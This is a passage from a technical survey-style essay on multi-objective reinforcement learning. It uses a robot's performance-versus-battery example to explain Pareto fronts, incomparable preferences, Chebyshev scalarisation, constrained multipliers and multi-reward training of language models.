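| 2 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 29 |
| 5 | 94% | 157 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 765 |

The last column's entry for two objectives comes from sorting the policies by their first score, highest first. The policy in place k is undominated exactly when its second score beats those of all k − 1 policies above it, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of undominated policies is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Repeating the argument for each further objective gives the other entries.

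Real objectives are rarely independent. Fewer pairs stay unranked if the objectives rise and fall together, and more do if they compete. No mixture of Fast and Slow dominates any other, even though there are only two objectives.

### Learning without a best action

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single reward, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves this estimate towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). If the estimates are vectors, several actions in s′ may be undominated, in which case the maximum has no single value.

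Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, introduced Pareto Q-learning, the method that found the whole front on Deep Sea Treasure. It stores a set of vectors for each action. If the action always leads to the same next state, the update is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γ ND(all vectors in Q(s′, a′), for every action a′).

ND removes the dominated vectors, and ⊕ adds the reward vector R(s, a) to each of those that remain. In their example, an action pays (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three final actions, worth (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). Suppose there is also a fourth, worth (0.8, 0.3), and that γ = 1. The update then works as follows:

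1. Collect the four vectors available in the next state.
2. Remove (0.8, 0.3), because (0.9, 0.5) dominates it.
3. Add (0.2, 0) to the other three, which gives (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6).

The algorithm stores the average immediate reward and the set of future vectors separately, and adds them only when it needs the total. Otherwise it would have to match each old total with one of the new vectors, which fails during learning because vectors enter and leave the next state's set.

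Following a learned policy also takes more care. To achieve a return of (2.2, 0.4), an agent subtracts the (0.2, 0) it expects from the first step, then picks an action worth (2.0, 0.4). It can't pick any undominated action at each step. Balanced is undominated every morning, but two Balanced days total (8, 8), while a Fast day and a Slow day total (10, 10).

An agent still has to compare sets of vectors when it explores. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried scoring each action by the hypervolume of its set, scoring it by the number of undominated vectors in its set, and choosing at random among actions with at least one such vector. On a grid with unreliable moves, both scoring rules favoured some areas so strongly that the agent stopped updating its estimates elsewhere. The random choice, which adds no ranking beyond dominance, covered the Pareto front more evenly.

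The sets of undominated return vectors can become very large. Suppose the robot chooses Fast or Slow each morning for n days, and the owner discounts each later day by a further factor of 0.9. Each of the 2ⁿ schedules has a different return vector, and none dominates another because the two returns always have the same sum. After 20 days, the algorithm has to keep more than a million vectors. Random transitions make this worse because the algorithm has to combine vectors from different states. If an action can lead to either of two states with ten vectors each, pairing every vector from one with every vector from the other gives up to 100 vectors.

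A planner can store fewer policies by ignoring small differences in return. Roijers and colleagues describe an approximate front that contains, for every policy, one that is at most ε worse on each objective. If both of the robot's returns lie between 0 and 10 and ε is 1, ten policies are always enough, because the planner can divide performance into ten bands and keep the policy with the most battery charge in each. The same construction may need 10,000 policies for five objectives, so the approximation helps much less when there are many objectives.

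### Which policies to keep

A planner that can't identify one best policy can return a set of policies and let the owner choose. The required size of the set depends on which trade-off rules the owner might use. Roijers and colleagues define a coverage set for a family of rules as a set that contains at least one optimal policy for every rule in the family.

A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every weighted sum. A Pareto coverage set has one policy for each vector on the Pareto front, which is enough for any rule under which a higher return on any objective never lowers the score. Other families of scoring rules need other sets. One such family is the weighted minimum, which scores a policy by the smaller of w × performance and (1 − w) × battery, with w strictly between 0 and 1.

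| Rules the set must cover | Robot keeps to one mode | Robot may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Every weighted sum | Fast and Slow | Fast and Slow |
| Every weighted minimum | Balanced | All mixtures of Fast and Slow, without the two pure modes |
| Every rule under which more is never worse | Fast, Slow and Balanced | The whole line from Fast to Slow |

If the robot must keep to one mode, Fast and Slow both score 0 under every weighted minimum. The convex coverage set therefore contains no policy that scores above 0 for an owner with such a rule, however many weights the planner tried. If the robot may randomise, the best mixture uses Fast with probability 1 − w, so no finite list of policies includes the best one for every w.

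The planner doesn't have to store that whole line, since choosing between Fast and Slow with a biased coin can produce any point on it. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a planner needs a Pareto coverage set only when the rule may be non-linear and the policy must be deterministic. Otherwise, a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough, with mixing where necessary. They call this surprising, given how often researchers target the Pareto front.

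The term "convex coverage set" has two meanings. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, removes only the vectors that some mixture dominates. For a robot that may randomise, this leaves the whole line. Roijers and colleagues also let the planner drop policies that are optimal only in a tie, which leaves Fast and Slow. Two papers can therefore report sets of very different sizes for the same problem.

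All the sets in the table assume that the owner applies the rule to expected returns. An owner who judges each day by its smaller return prefers Balanced to any mixture of Fast and Slow, but a planner that compares averages and allows mixtures would already have discarded Balanced. For owners who judge each day separately, Röpke defines solution sets by comparing whole distributions of returns.

Extra assumptions can shrink a set considerably. Roijers and colleagues mention a fairness condition under which a smaller gap between the objectives is better when the total is the same. All mixtures of Fast and Slow have a total of 10, so only (5, 5) remains. But the condition makes sense only if a unit of performance and a unit of battery are worth the same, which is already much of what the weights were supposed to specify.

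### A trade-off that exists but is unknown

Sometimes two policies are unranked only because a number is missing. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport system that balances delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners can compute a coverage set in advance and use each day's price to choose a policy from it.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mining company that could break a supply contract for a chance of a larger yield. The company knows the contractual penalty but not the cost to its reputation. Any single value for that cost would rank all the policies. They suggest training policies for many possible values and letting the managers choose between those policies.

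Rough knowledge of the weights is enough to rank some pairs of options. If the weight on performance is between 0.45 and 0.55, Fast and Slow each score between 4.5 and 5.5, while Balanced always scores 4. The owner can therefore rank Balanced last without knowing whether Fast is better than Slow.

Other cases are less clear. A new railway line might speed up the transport system but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision may fall to a committee whose members disagree. Roijers and colleagues recommend showing people the available policies, because weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between real options. They also assume that whoever chooses is applying some trade-off rule, perhaps unknowingly.

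That is a strong assumption, because people sometimes have to pick one of two options without thinking that it is at least as good as the other. Their choice therefore doesn't prove that a rule exists. The planner computes the same set whether the weight is unknown or doesn't exist, but further questions can narrow down the weight only if it exists.

### Unranked options are not ties

Suppose the owner can't rank Fast and Slow. A small improvement to one of them can show that they are not tied. An engineer adjusts Fast so that it leaves a little charge in the battery, and its returns become (10, 0.1). The owner prefers the improved mode to the original. If Fast and Slow had been equally good, the improved mode would also have to be better than Slow. But the owner may still be unable to rank the improved mode against Slow, in which case the original pair was not a tie.

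Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

No single reward can record these judgements by giving unranked options equal values. Fast would have to equal Slow, and Slow would have to equal the improved Fast, so the improvement would add no value. An agent that swaps freely between unranked options can also end up worse off, because it could trade the improved Fast for Slow, then Slow for the original Fast, which leaves it with less charge.

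However, the argument does not prove that the owner has no trade-off. The improved Fast beats Slow only if the weight on performance is above about 0.497. An owner who has a fixed weight, but knows only that it is between 0.45 and 0.55, would also hesitate over both comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this reply, that the options have an order but we don't know it, as well as the view that "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does.

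Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, offers another explanation. She argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they are too different to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and a chain of small improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

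For reward design, the disagreement about parity matters less than whether the owner merely doesn't know the weights. If so, some scalar reward may still be correct. But no scalar reward is correct if the options are incomparable or on a par, because any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order.

### Utility theory without completeness

The completeness axiom rules out unranked pairs, and economists have worked out what remains of utility theory without it. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) considered it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard of rationality. In his theory, if A is preferred to B, then A has the higher expected utility, but A can also have the higher expected utility when the two are unranked.

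A weighted sum with positive weights always scores an option higher than any option it dominates. But it also ranks or ties Fast and Slow, even though dominance does neither, so the score doesn't show that other choices were open.

Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title because one of the theorems was false as stated. The theorem does hold if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as in dominance on a fixed list of expected returns.

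A set of utility functions can also record the unranked pairs. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that such a set always exists under the other standard axioms and a technical condition on the outcomes. If the set contains just performance and battery, this rule is the ordinary comparison of vector returns. If it instead contains the weighted sums at 0.45 and 0.55, Fast and Slow both rank above Balanced but remain unranked against each other. The mathematics is the same whether the owner doesn't know the exact weight or the owner's preferences determine only a range.

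### Are any policies really incomparable?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues doubt that happiness and justice can be compared, and ask how a walk on the beach and a breakfast could be measured in the same currency. These examples combine two problems that Chang separates in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures their value. They are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation, such as parity, holds between them.

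Options can be ranked without a common unit of value. In Chang's example, giving money to Oxfam may be morally better than buying a car with it, even if nothing measures the value of both. A scalar reward requires both comparability and a common scale, as Abel and colleagues say, but completeness by itself rules out only incomparability. The common scale comes from combining completeness with the other axioms of expected utility.

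Chang also argues that things can only be compared in some respect. A stick may be longer than a billiard ball, but it is not simply greater. Abel and colleagues cite this remark in support of their doubts, but it also seems to support the other side. A designer who specifies what the robot is for supplies that respect, and some of the incomparability may then disappear.

Particular options can be comparable even when the abstract values behind them are not. Chang notes that even if happiness and the pleasure of food are incomparable as contributions to a good life, achieving a lifelong goal may still be comparable with a lukewarm cup of coffee. Similarly, an owner who can't say whether performance or battery charge matters more may easily choose (9, 4) over (0, 5). A designer needs to compare the available policies, so examples about happiness and justice are weak evidence that completeness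 fails for a given task. Better evidence would be a choice that stays hard after one option is slightly improved and the chooser learns more about both.

### Learning from "I can't compare these"

Many systems learn a reward from people who compare two runs and say which is better. If someone can't choose, designers commonly discard the comparison. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep these comparisons in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They let the expert answer that the first run is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable, then fit a utility with several dimensions to the answers.

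In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between the two runs vary more from one objective to another. With propensity towards indifference set to 1, propensity towards incomparability to 0 and sensitivity to conflict to 1, the most likely answer for two identical runs is "equally good", at 48%. For Fast against Slow, where the differences are 10 and −10, the answer is almost certainly "incomparable". If Fast and Slow had the same score, a model with a single utility could not distinguish them from a pair of identical runs.

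The extra answer makes learning harder. Along the line of differences from (10, −10) through (0, 0) to (−10, 10), "incomparable" should be likely at both ends and unlikely in the middle, so the training loss for that answer is low, then high, then low again. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they require can avoid this kind of non-convexity, so training may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

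Even unlimited answers may not be enough to identify the objectives. In one model, the answers always determine the sum of the utilities. With two objectives, they also determine the individual utilities, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities can fit the same answers.

Drago and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may also fail to choose because the question is ambiguous or the information is incomplete, but they model only conflict between objectives. The label "incomparable" does not show which reason applies. If the expert knows how to trade off the objectives but needs more information to choose, the model will treat temporary uncertainty as a lasting conflict.

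## What is used instead of a weighted sum, and what it costs

The robot's owner may know exactly which trade-off they want and still find no weights that produce it. Researchers mainly use four replacements for the weighted sum: a rule that penalises the largest shortfall, a constraint, a strict order of priority, and gradient ascent on a non-linear function of the expected returns. In their most workable forms, all except strict priority still compute a weighted sum at every update, but with weights that change during training instead of the ordinary method's fixed ones.

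### Penalising the largest shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation (some papers write "Tchebycheff") starts from an ideal point z, which holds the best return the owner could hope for on each objective. It selects the policy π that minimises

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ(π)).

For the robot, take the ideal point (10, 10) and weights of 0.5:

| Mode | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10, 0) | 0 and 10 | 0 and 5 | 5 |
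| Slow (0, 10) | 10 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Balanced (4, 4) | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 |

Balanced wins for every performance weight between 0.375 and 0.625. A mode at (9, 0.9), which no weighted sum selects, wins at a performance weight of 0.9. If the robot may randomise, the half-and-half mixture at (5, 5) beats Balanced, with a largest weighted shortfall of 2.5.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) presents the rule as a response to the weighted sum's failure on concave fronts. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) credits Van Moffaert and colleagues with proposing it for reinforcement learning, and adds that the rule does not depend on the weights. This last claim is too strong, because the robot goes back to Fast at a performance weight of 0.7.

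Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the known lemma that a policy is optimal for some Chebyshev weights exactly when no other policy is strictly better on every objective. The rule can therefore reach the whole Pareto front, but it can also reach some dominated policies. A robot mode at (4, 5) would dominate Balanced, yet the two would tie because both have a largest weighted shortfall of 3. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) breaks such ties by adding a small multiple ρ of the weighted sum. The multiple has to stay small. In the robot example, Fast and Slow overtake Balanced once ρ exceeds 2.

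Someone also has to supply the ideal point. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang and colleagues note that a learning agent doesn't know it in advance, so they use a moving estimate. Hairi and colleagues use an upper bound on each return and say the bound need not be tight. That is true for the full set of policies the rule can reach as the weights vary, but for any fixed weights, the ideal point can affect which policy the rule picks. With equal weights and an ideal point of (20, 10), the robot picks Fast. A moving estimate can therefore change the trade-off during training.

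### Why the largest shortfall breaks value updates

Q-learning and similar algorithms rely on additive returns, which make the best way to continue from a state the same however the agent reached it. The largest shortfall across objectives is not additive, so when an agent minimizes it, the best way to continue can depend on the rewards already collected.

Suppose the robot has already earned (6, 0) and can now add (0, 6) or (3, 3). On their own, these options have largest weighted shortfalls from (10, 10) of 5 and 3.5, so an agent that compares only future returns picks (3, 3). But the totals would be (6, 6) and (9, 3), with largest weighted shortfalls of 2 and 3.5, so it should have picked (0, 6). This may partly explain why Shah and Jeewa's Chebyshev agents found so few treasures. Adding the running total to the state fixes the problem but makes the state space much larger.

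*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) avoids the problem for expected returns by rewriting the rule. The largest of several numbers is also the highest weighted average of them, so

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ) = maxᵤ Σ uᵢwᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ),

where the uᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The algorithm keeps a separate value function for each objective and alternates between two moves. It shifts u towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, then improves the policy on the reward Σ uᵢwᵢrᵢ. It also learns the best achievable return on each objective separately, which provides the ideal point.

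Each policy update now uses an ordinary weighted sum, so standard value updates work again. But Balanced, at (4, 4), never has the highest weighted sum, so the robot would alternate between Fast and Slow and average (5, 5). That average is better than Balanced if the robot may randomise, but if it may not, the rewritten algorithm never settles on Balanced, the mode that made Chebyshev scalarisation attractive.

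### The smooth version

A maximum has corners where its slope jumps, which is awkward for gradient methods. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) maximises a rounded version instead:

S = −μ log Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)/μ).

This ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall when μ is close to 0, and by the weighted sum when μ is very large. With the robot's numbers, Balanced beats Fast and Slow until μ reaches about 6.1 and then loses to both, so too much smoothing brings back the weighted sum's failure. The paper rescales each return by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. This gives μ a similar effect across tasks, but the effective weights shift as those extremes change.

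The evidence on the smooth version is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found it the most robust, as measured by hypervolume, of the rules they tried on highly non-convex fronts. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trained one method with the smooth version and with the weighted sum on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The smooth version had a hypervolume of 1.00 × 10⁸, against 1.24 × 10⁸ for the weighted sum, and its utility score was 18% lower. The experiment applied the formula to the reward at each step, so it provides little evidence about Chebyshev scalarisation of returns. The printed formula also favours the objective with the largest weighted surplus, which is nearly the reverse of the intended rule and may be a misprint.

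### Constraints with a moving multiplier

An owner can instead ask for the highest performance with an average battery return of at least 4. The usual method trains the robot on r₀ + λr₁, where r₀ is the performance reward, r₁ the battery reward and λ the multiplier. No fixed λ is enough, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(θ − J₁)).

Here θ is the threshold and η a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls while there is battery charge to spare. With η = 0.05 and a robot that finds the best mode in every round, this happens:

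| Round | Multiplier | Best mode | Battery return | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Fast | 0 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.15 | Slow | 10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | Fast | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Slow | 10 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | Fast | 0 | 0.95 |

The cycle then repeats. The policy oscillates because the best mode flips whenever λ crosses 1. Smaller steps keep λ closer to 1 but do not make the flips less frequent. Over the cycle, the returns average (6, 4), which is the constrained optimum. An owner can get this result on average by saving all five policies and picking one at random each morning, but if they keep only the last policy, the robot always runs in Fast mode and drains its battery.

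Szepesvári's remedy in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* is to change the policy slowly and the multiplier much faster. In his simulation of a single choice between two actions, the policy then settles at the right probability. When the speeds are reversed, as he says they are in nearly all papers that use two speeds, the policy keeps swinging between its extremes. Even the version that works converges slowly and oscillates, which worries him, and he had not seen a complete analysis of it.

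### Energy use under a speed requirement

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) is an early test of the method on robot control. Agents trained only on task reward often jerk their motors between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out hardware. A fixed penalty on effort helps only if someone finds the right size for it. Bohez and colleagues instead minimised effort while requiring a minimum level of task success.

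They made two changes to the basic method. Early in training the policy violates the constraint, and the multiplier can grow large enough to destabilise learning, so they rescaled the two terms to make their weights always add up to 1. They also trained a network to output a separate multiplier for each state, because a robot can meet a target for average speed by alternating between moving too slowly and too fast.

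Their main energy test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, on rough ground. In the fixed-penalty runs below, speed above the target earned no extra reward. The target was 0.5 metres per second:

| Method | Speed relative to target (m/s) | Power penalty (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.003 | −0.50 | 61 |
| Fixed weight of 0.001 | +0.13 | 251 |
| Fixed weight of 0.0003 | +0.13 | 333 |
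| Fixed weight of 0.0001 | +0.26 | 808 |
| Adjusted multipliers | +0.05 | 143 |

The constrained robot came closest to the target speed and used 43% less power than a robot trained with the best fixed weight that produced walking. But at a target of 0.1 metres per second, a robot trained with a fixed weight of 0.001 came equally close and used less power.

When Bohez and colleagues removed the cap on the speed reward, the largest weight made the robot stand still and the other three sent it to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second. None produced a moderate walk. A concave front would cause this kind of jump, but four weights are too few to rule out a narrow range of weights that produces a moderate walk.

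With a single multiplier for all states, the Minitaur swung between too slow and too fast for much of training, though it eventually converged. The separate multipliers tracked the target more closely. On a simulated humanoid that only had to stand, the constrained agent cut the control penalty by 80% relative to the benchmark's standard reward, with no loss of task reward. The study's one physical robot, an arm reaching for a target, had to keep a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time and had no energy goal.

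Later work has kept the moving multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the current multipliers to the agent's state so that it can react to them while it acts. Others have applied the method to language models, with less success.

### Strict priority

An owner who puts performance first and uses battery charge only to break ties needs no weights. In a small problem, the agent can learn in three steps:

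1. Learn Q₁(s, a), the best achievable performance after taking action a in state s.
2. In each state, keep only the actions whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of the highest.
3. Learn the best battery return using only the actions that remain.

This removes the need to find a weight large enough for the environment. Value updates also work, because each stage is an ordinary problem with one reward.

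The tolerance τ is hard to choose. With τ = 0, two actions that really tie at 10 may have learned values of 10.02 and 9.97, so noise decides between them instead of battery charge. A larger τ fixes that but gives up some performance at every step. The total loss can reach τ/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 a tolerance of 0.1 may lose a whole unit. It also lets the robot choose a mode at (9.9, 9) over Fast. Many owners would be glad of that, which suggests they never held a strict priority.

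### Following the gradient of a non-linear rule

If the owner's rule is a smooth function f of the expected returns, the agent can climb it directly. By the chain rule,

∇f(J) = Σ (∂f/∂Jᵢ) ∇Jᵢ.

The agent estimates its current returns, computes the slopes ∂f/∂Jᵢ, takes one ordinary policy-gradient step with those slopes as weights, and repeats.

Suppose the owner scores policies by log J₁ + log J₂, and the robot currently uses Fast 80% of the time, for returns of (8, 2). The weights are then 1/8 on performance and 1/2 on battery, so the next update makes Slow more likely. At (5, 5) the weights have become equal and the policy stops changing. A fixed weighted sum with equal weights gives every mixture of Fast and Slow the same score, so it could have left the robot at any of them.

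The method works for rules applied to expected returns, but not for rules that judge each run separately. Noise in the estimates also biases the weights. For example, if the true battery return is 2 but the robot estimates it as 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the average weight is 0.67 instead of 0.5. With a neural network, or a rule that isn't concave, the method may find only a local optimum.

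Hairi and colleagues combine gradients with Chebyshev scalarisation in an algorithm called MOCHA. It estimates a value function and a gradient for each objective, then computes weights that favour objectives with large shortfalls while also trying to find a direction that improves every objective. They prove that MOCHA approaches a Pareto-stationary policy, meaning that no small change to the policy would improve every objective at once. This is weaker than Pareto optimality, because a larger change might still help.

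To get the guaranteed speed, Hairi and colleagues shrink the adjustments to the weights as p²/t² at step t, where p is the smallest preference weight. With five equal preferences of 0.2, the adjustments add up to less than 0.07, so the weights stay close to their starting values and the theorem covers little more than an ordinary weighted sum. On recorded data from a short-video app, MOCHA ranked first of five methods on clicks, likes and watch time, third on dislikes and fourth on comments.

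### Language models with several rewards

Developers often want a language model's answers to be correct, clear and short at once. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of combining rewards for such objectives, including the weighted sum, an adjusted multiplier, smooth Chebyshev scalarisation and MGDA, which looks for a gradient direction that improves every objective. They say "interference" occurs when one objective falls clearly from its peak while another improves.

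Their main test used mathematics problems, with one reward each for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters with each of the nine methods and one of their own. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs and always reduced accuracy. Of those 19 runs, 18 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On both, every existing method except PAMA lost at least 0.10 in accuracy from its peak, and MGDA lost the most, at 0.42. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum showed interference. Larger models followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

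Unstable training explains only part of the drop. With accuracy as the only reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base ended at 0.535, which was 0.059 below its peak. With all three rewards weighted equally, it ended at 0.359, which was 0.141 below its peak, and its answers shrank to about 113 tokens.

In a second test, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model had to follow checkable instructions such as a required format. "Helpfulness" here is only a word count, capped at 150 words. The last column gives the plain average of the three scores:

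| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.771 |
| Weighted sum, 0.55 on helpfulness | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.854 |
| Adjusted multiplier | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.691 |
| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.414 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.833 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 | 0.432 |

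The multiplier method followed the most instructions but missed its conciseness requirement of 0.85. Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation collapsed to one-token answers, and PAMA collapsed to maximum-length answers.

### Why PAMA did well in one study and badly in another

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) had reported much better results for PAMA. He and Maghsudi wanted the benefits of MGDA without comparing full gradients, which takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. PAMA instead uses advantages, each a single number for how much better a response did than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero, then finds the weighted average of the objectives' advantages that is closest to zero.

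For non-negative numbers, that average is the smallest of them. The formula therefore gives no learning signal when applied to a single response, unless that response did better than expected on every objective.

He and Maghsudi used PAMA to train GPT-2 for positive sentiment, GPT-2 XL for humour and LLaMA-2 7B for harmlessness. It beat a fixed weighted sum and a less computationally demanding version of MGDA in all three tests. But the second reward was always for longer text, and a model can often write more without lowering the first reward. Lu and Jiang rewarded short answers, and their mathematics model started with an accuracy of 0.02, so few responses could have done well on every reward. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, although neither tests it.

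He and Maghsudi also prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. Their proof treats the policy as a single number and drops the average over responses. With many responses, weights that cancel the advantages for one response need not cancel the overall gradients, so the method could stop before reaching such a point.

### The shape of the trade-off or the optimiser?

A concave front can make a policy impossible to find with a weighted sum, but the policy that maximises the sum can still be reached. In the instruction-following results, the equal-weight run averaged 0.771, while the run with more weight on helpfulness averaged 0.854. The equal-weight run therefore missed a policy that scored higher on its own objective, which suggests that the optimiser was at fault. The averages are only roughly comparable because each run measures conciseness against its own past answers, but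 the gap remains when conciseness is excluded. Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation failed more clearly, since it is meant to limit the largest shortfall but left helpfulness at zero.

The mathematics results are less clear. Training on accuracy alone gives an average of 0.675 over the three rewards, against 0.773 for the equal-weight run, so by the standard of equal weights, giving up accuracy for shorter answers was the right choice. The conciseness term also rewards only answers shorter than the run's average so far, so the pressure to shorten never quite ends. Some of this "interference" may just come from a poor choice of weights and rewards. Still, most methods improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the rewards alone do not make the loss of accuracy unavoidable.

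Conflicting gradients are not the explanation either. Lu and Jiang found that the gradients of the different objectives rarely pointed in opposite directions. They propose a different test, based on the first-order effect of a small update:

change in objective i ≈ η × Cov(rᵢ, s),

where s is the combined score. An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. Their own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when this covariance falls below a target. On the mathematics task, the highest target they tried raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that this is a different trade-off, not an improvement on every objective. The covariance also failed to predict the original decline, because it was negative for fewer than 1% of the mathematics prompts.

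### The case for keeping the weighted sum

A weighted sum works with any standard algorithm, needs no ideal point, threshold or running total, and has a deterministic optimum in any finite decision process. If the owner cares about expected returns and the robot may randomise, the front is convex and some choice of weights will find each of its corners. The replacements fix failures of the weighted sum, but each adds something to estimate or tune, and the language-model results show that this can go badly wrong.

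*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* keeps the weighted sum but applies it later. Its method, D³PO, builds on PPO, a standard algorithm that "clips" each update so that no action's probability changes too much at once. D³PO clips each objective's update separately and then applies the weights, whereas most methods use the weights to combine the objectives' advantages before clipping.

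Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 for performance and −2 for battery, with equal weights. Combining the advantages early cancels them, so the agent learns nothing from the action. Combining them late has the same result at the start of an update, because the two gradients also cancel. The results differ once the action's probability has risen past the clipping limit, say by 30% when the limit is 20%. PPO then ignores the positive advantage but not the negative one, so the update pushes the probability back down. The paper reports that early weighting removes 60–65% of the advantages' total size, but much of that is disagreement between the objectives, which late weighting also cancels unless clipping removes one of the gradients.

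The method also penalises the policy for behaving alike under different weights. Removing either of the two changes left the simulated humanoid with a single solution. With both, D³PO reached a hypervolume of 288,000 on a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, against 117,000 for the best of five other methods. On a building-control task with nine objectives, it led by about 22%.

The paper attributes these gains to better optimisation and says that D³PO, like any weighted-sum method, remains limited on concave fronts.
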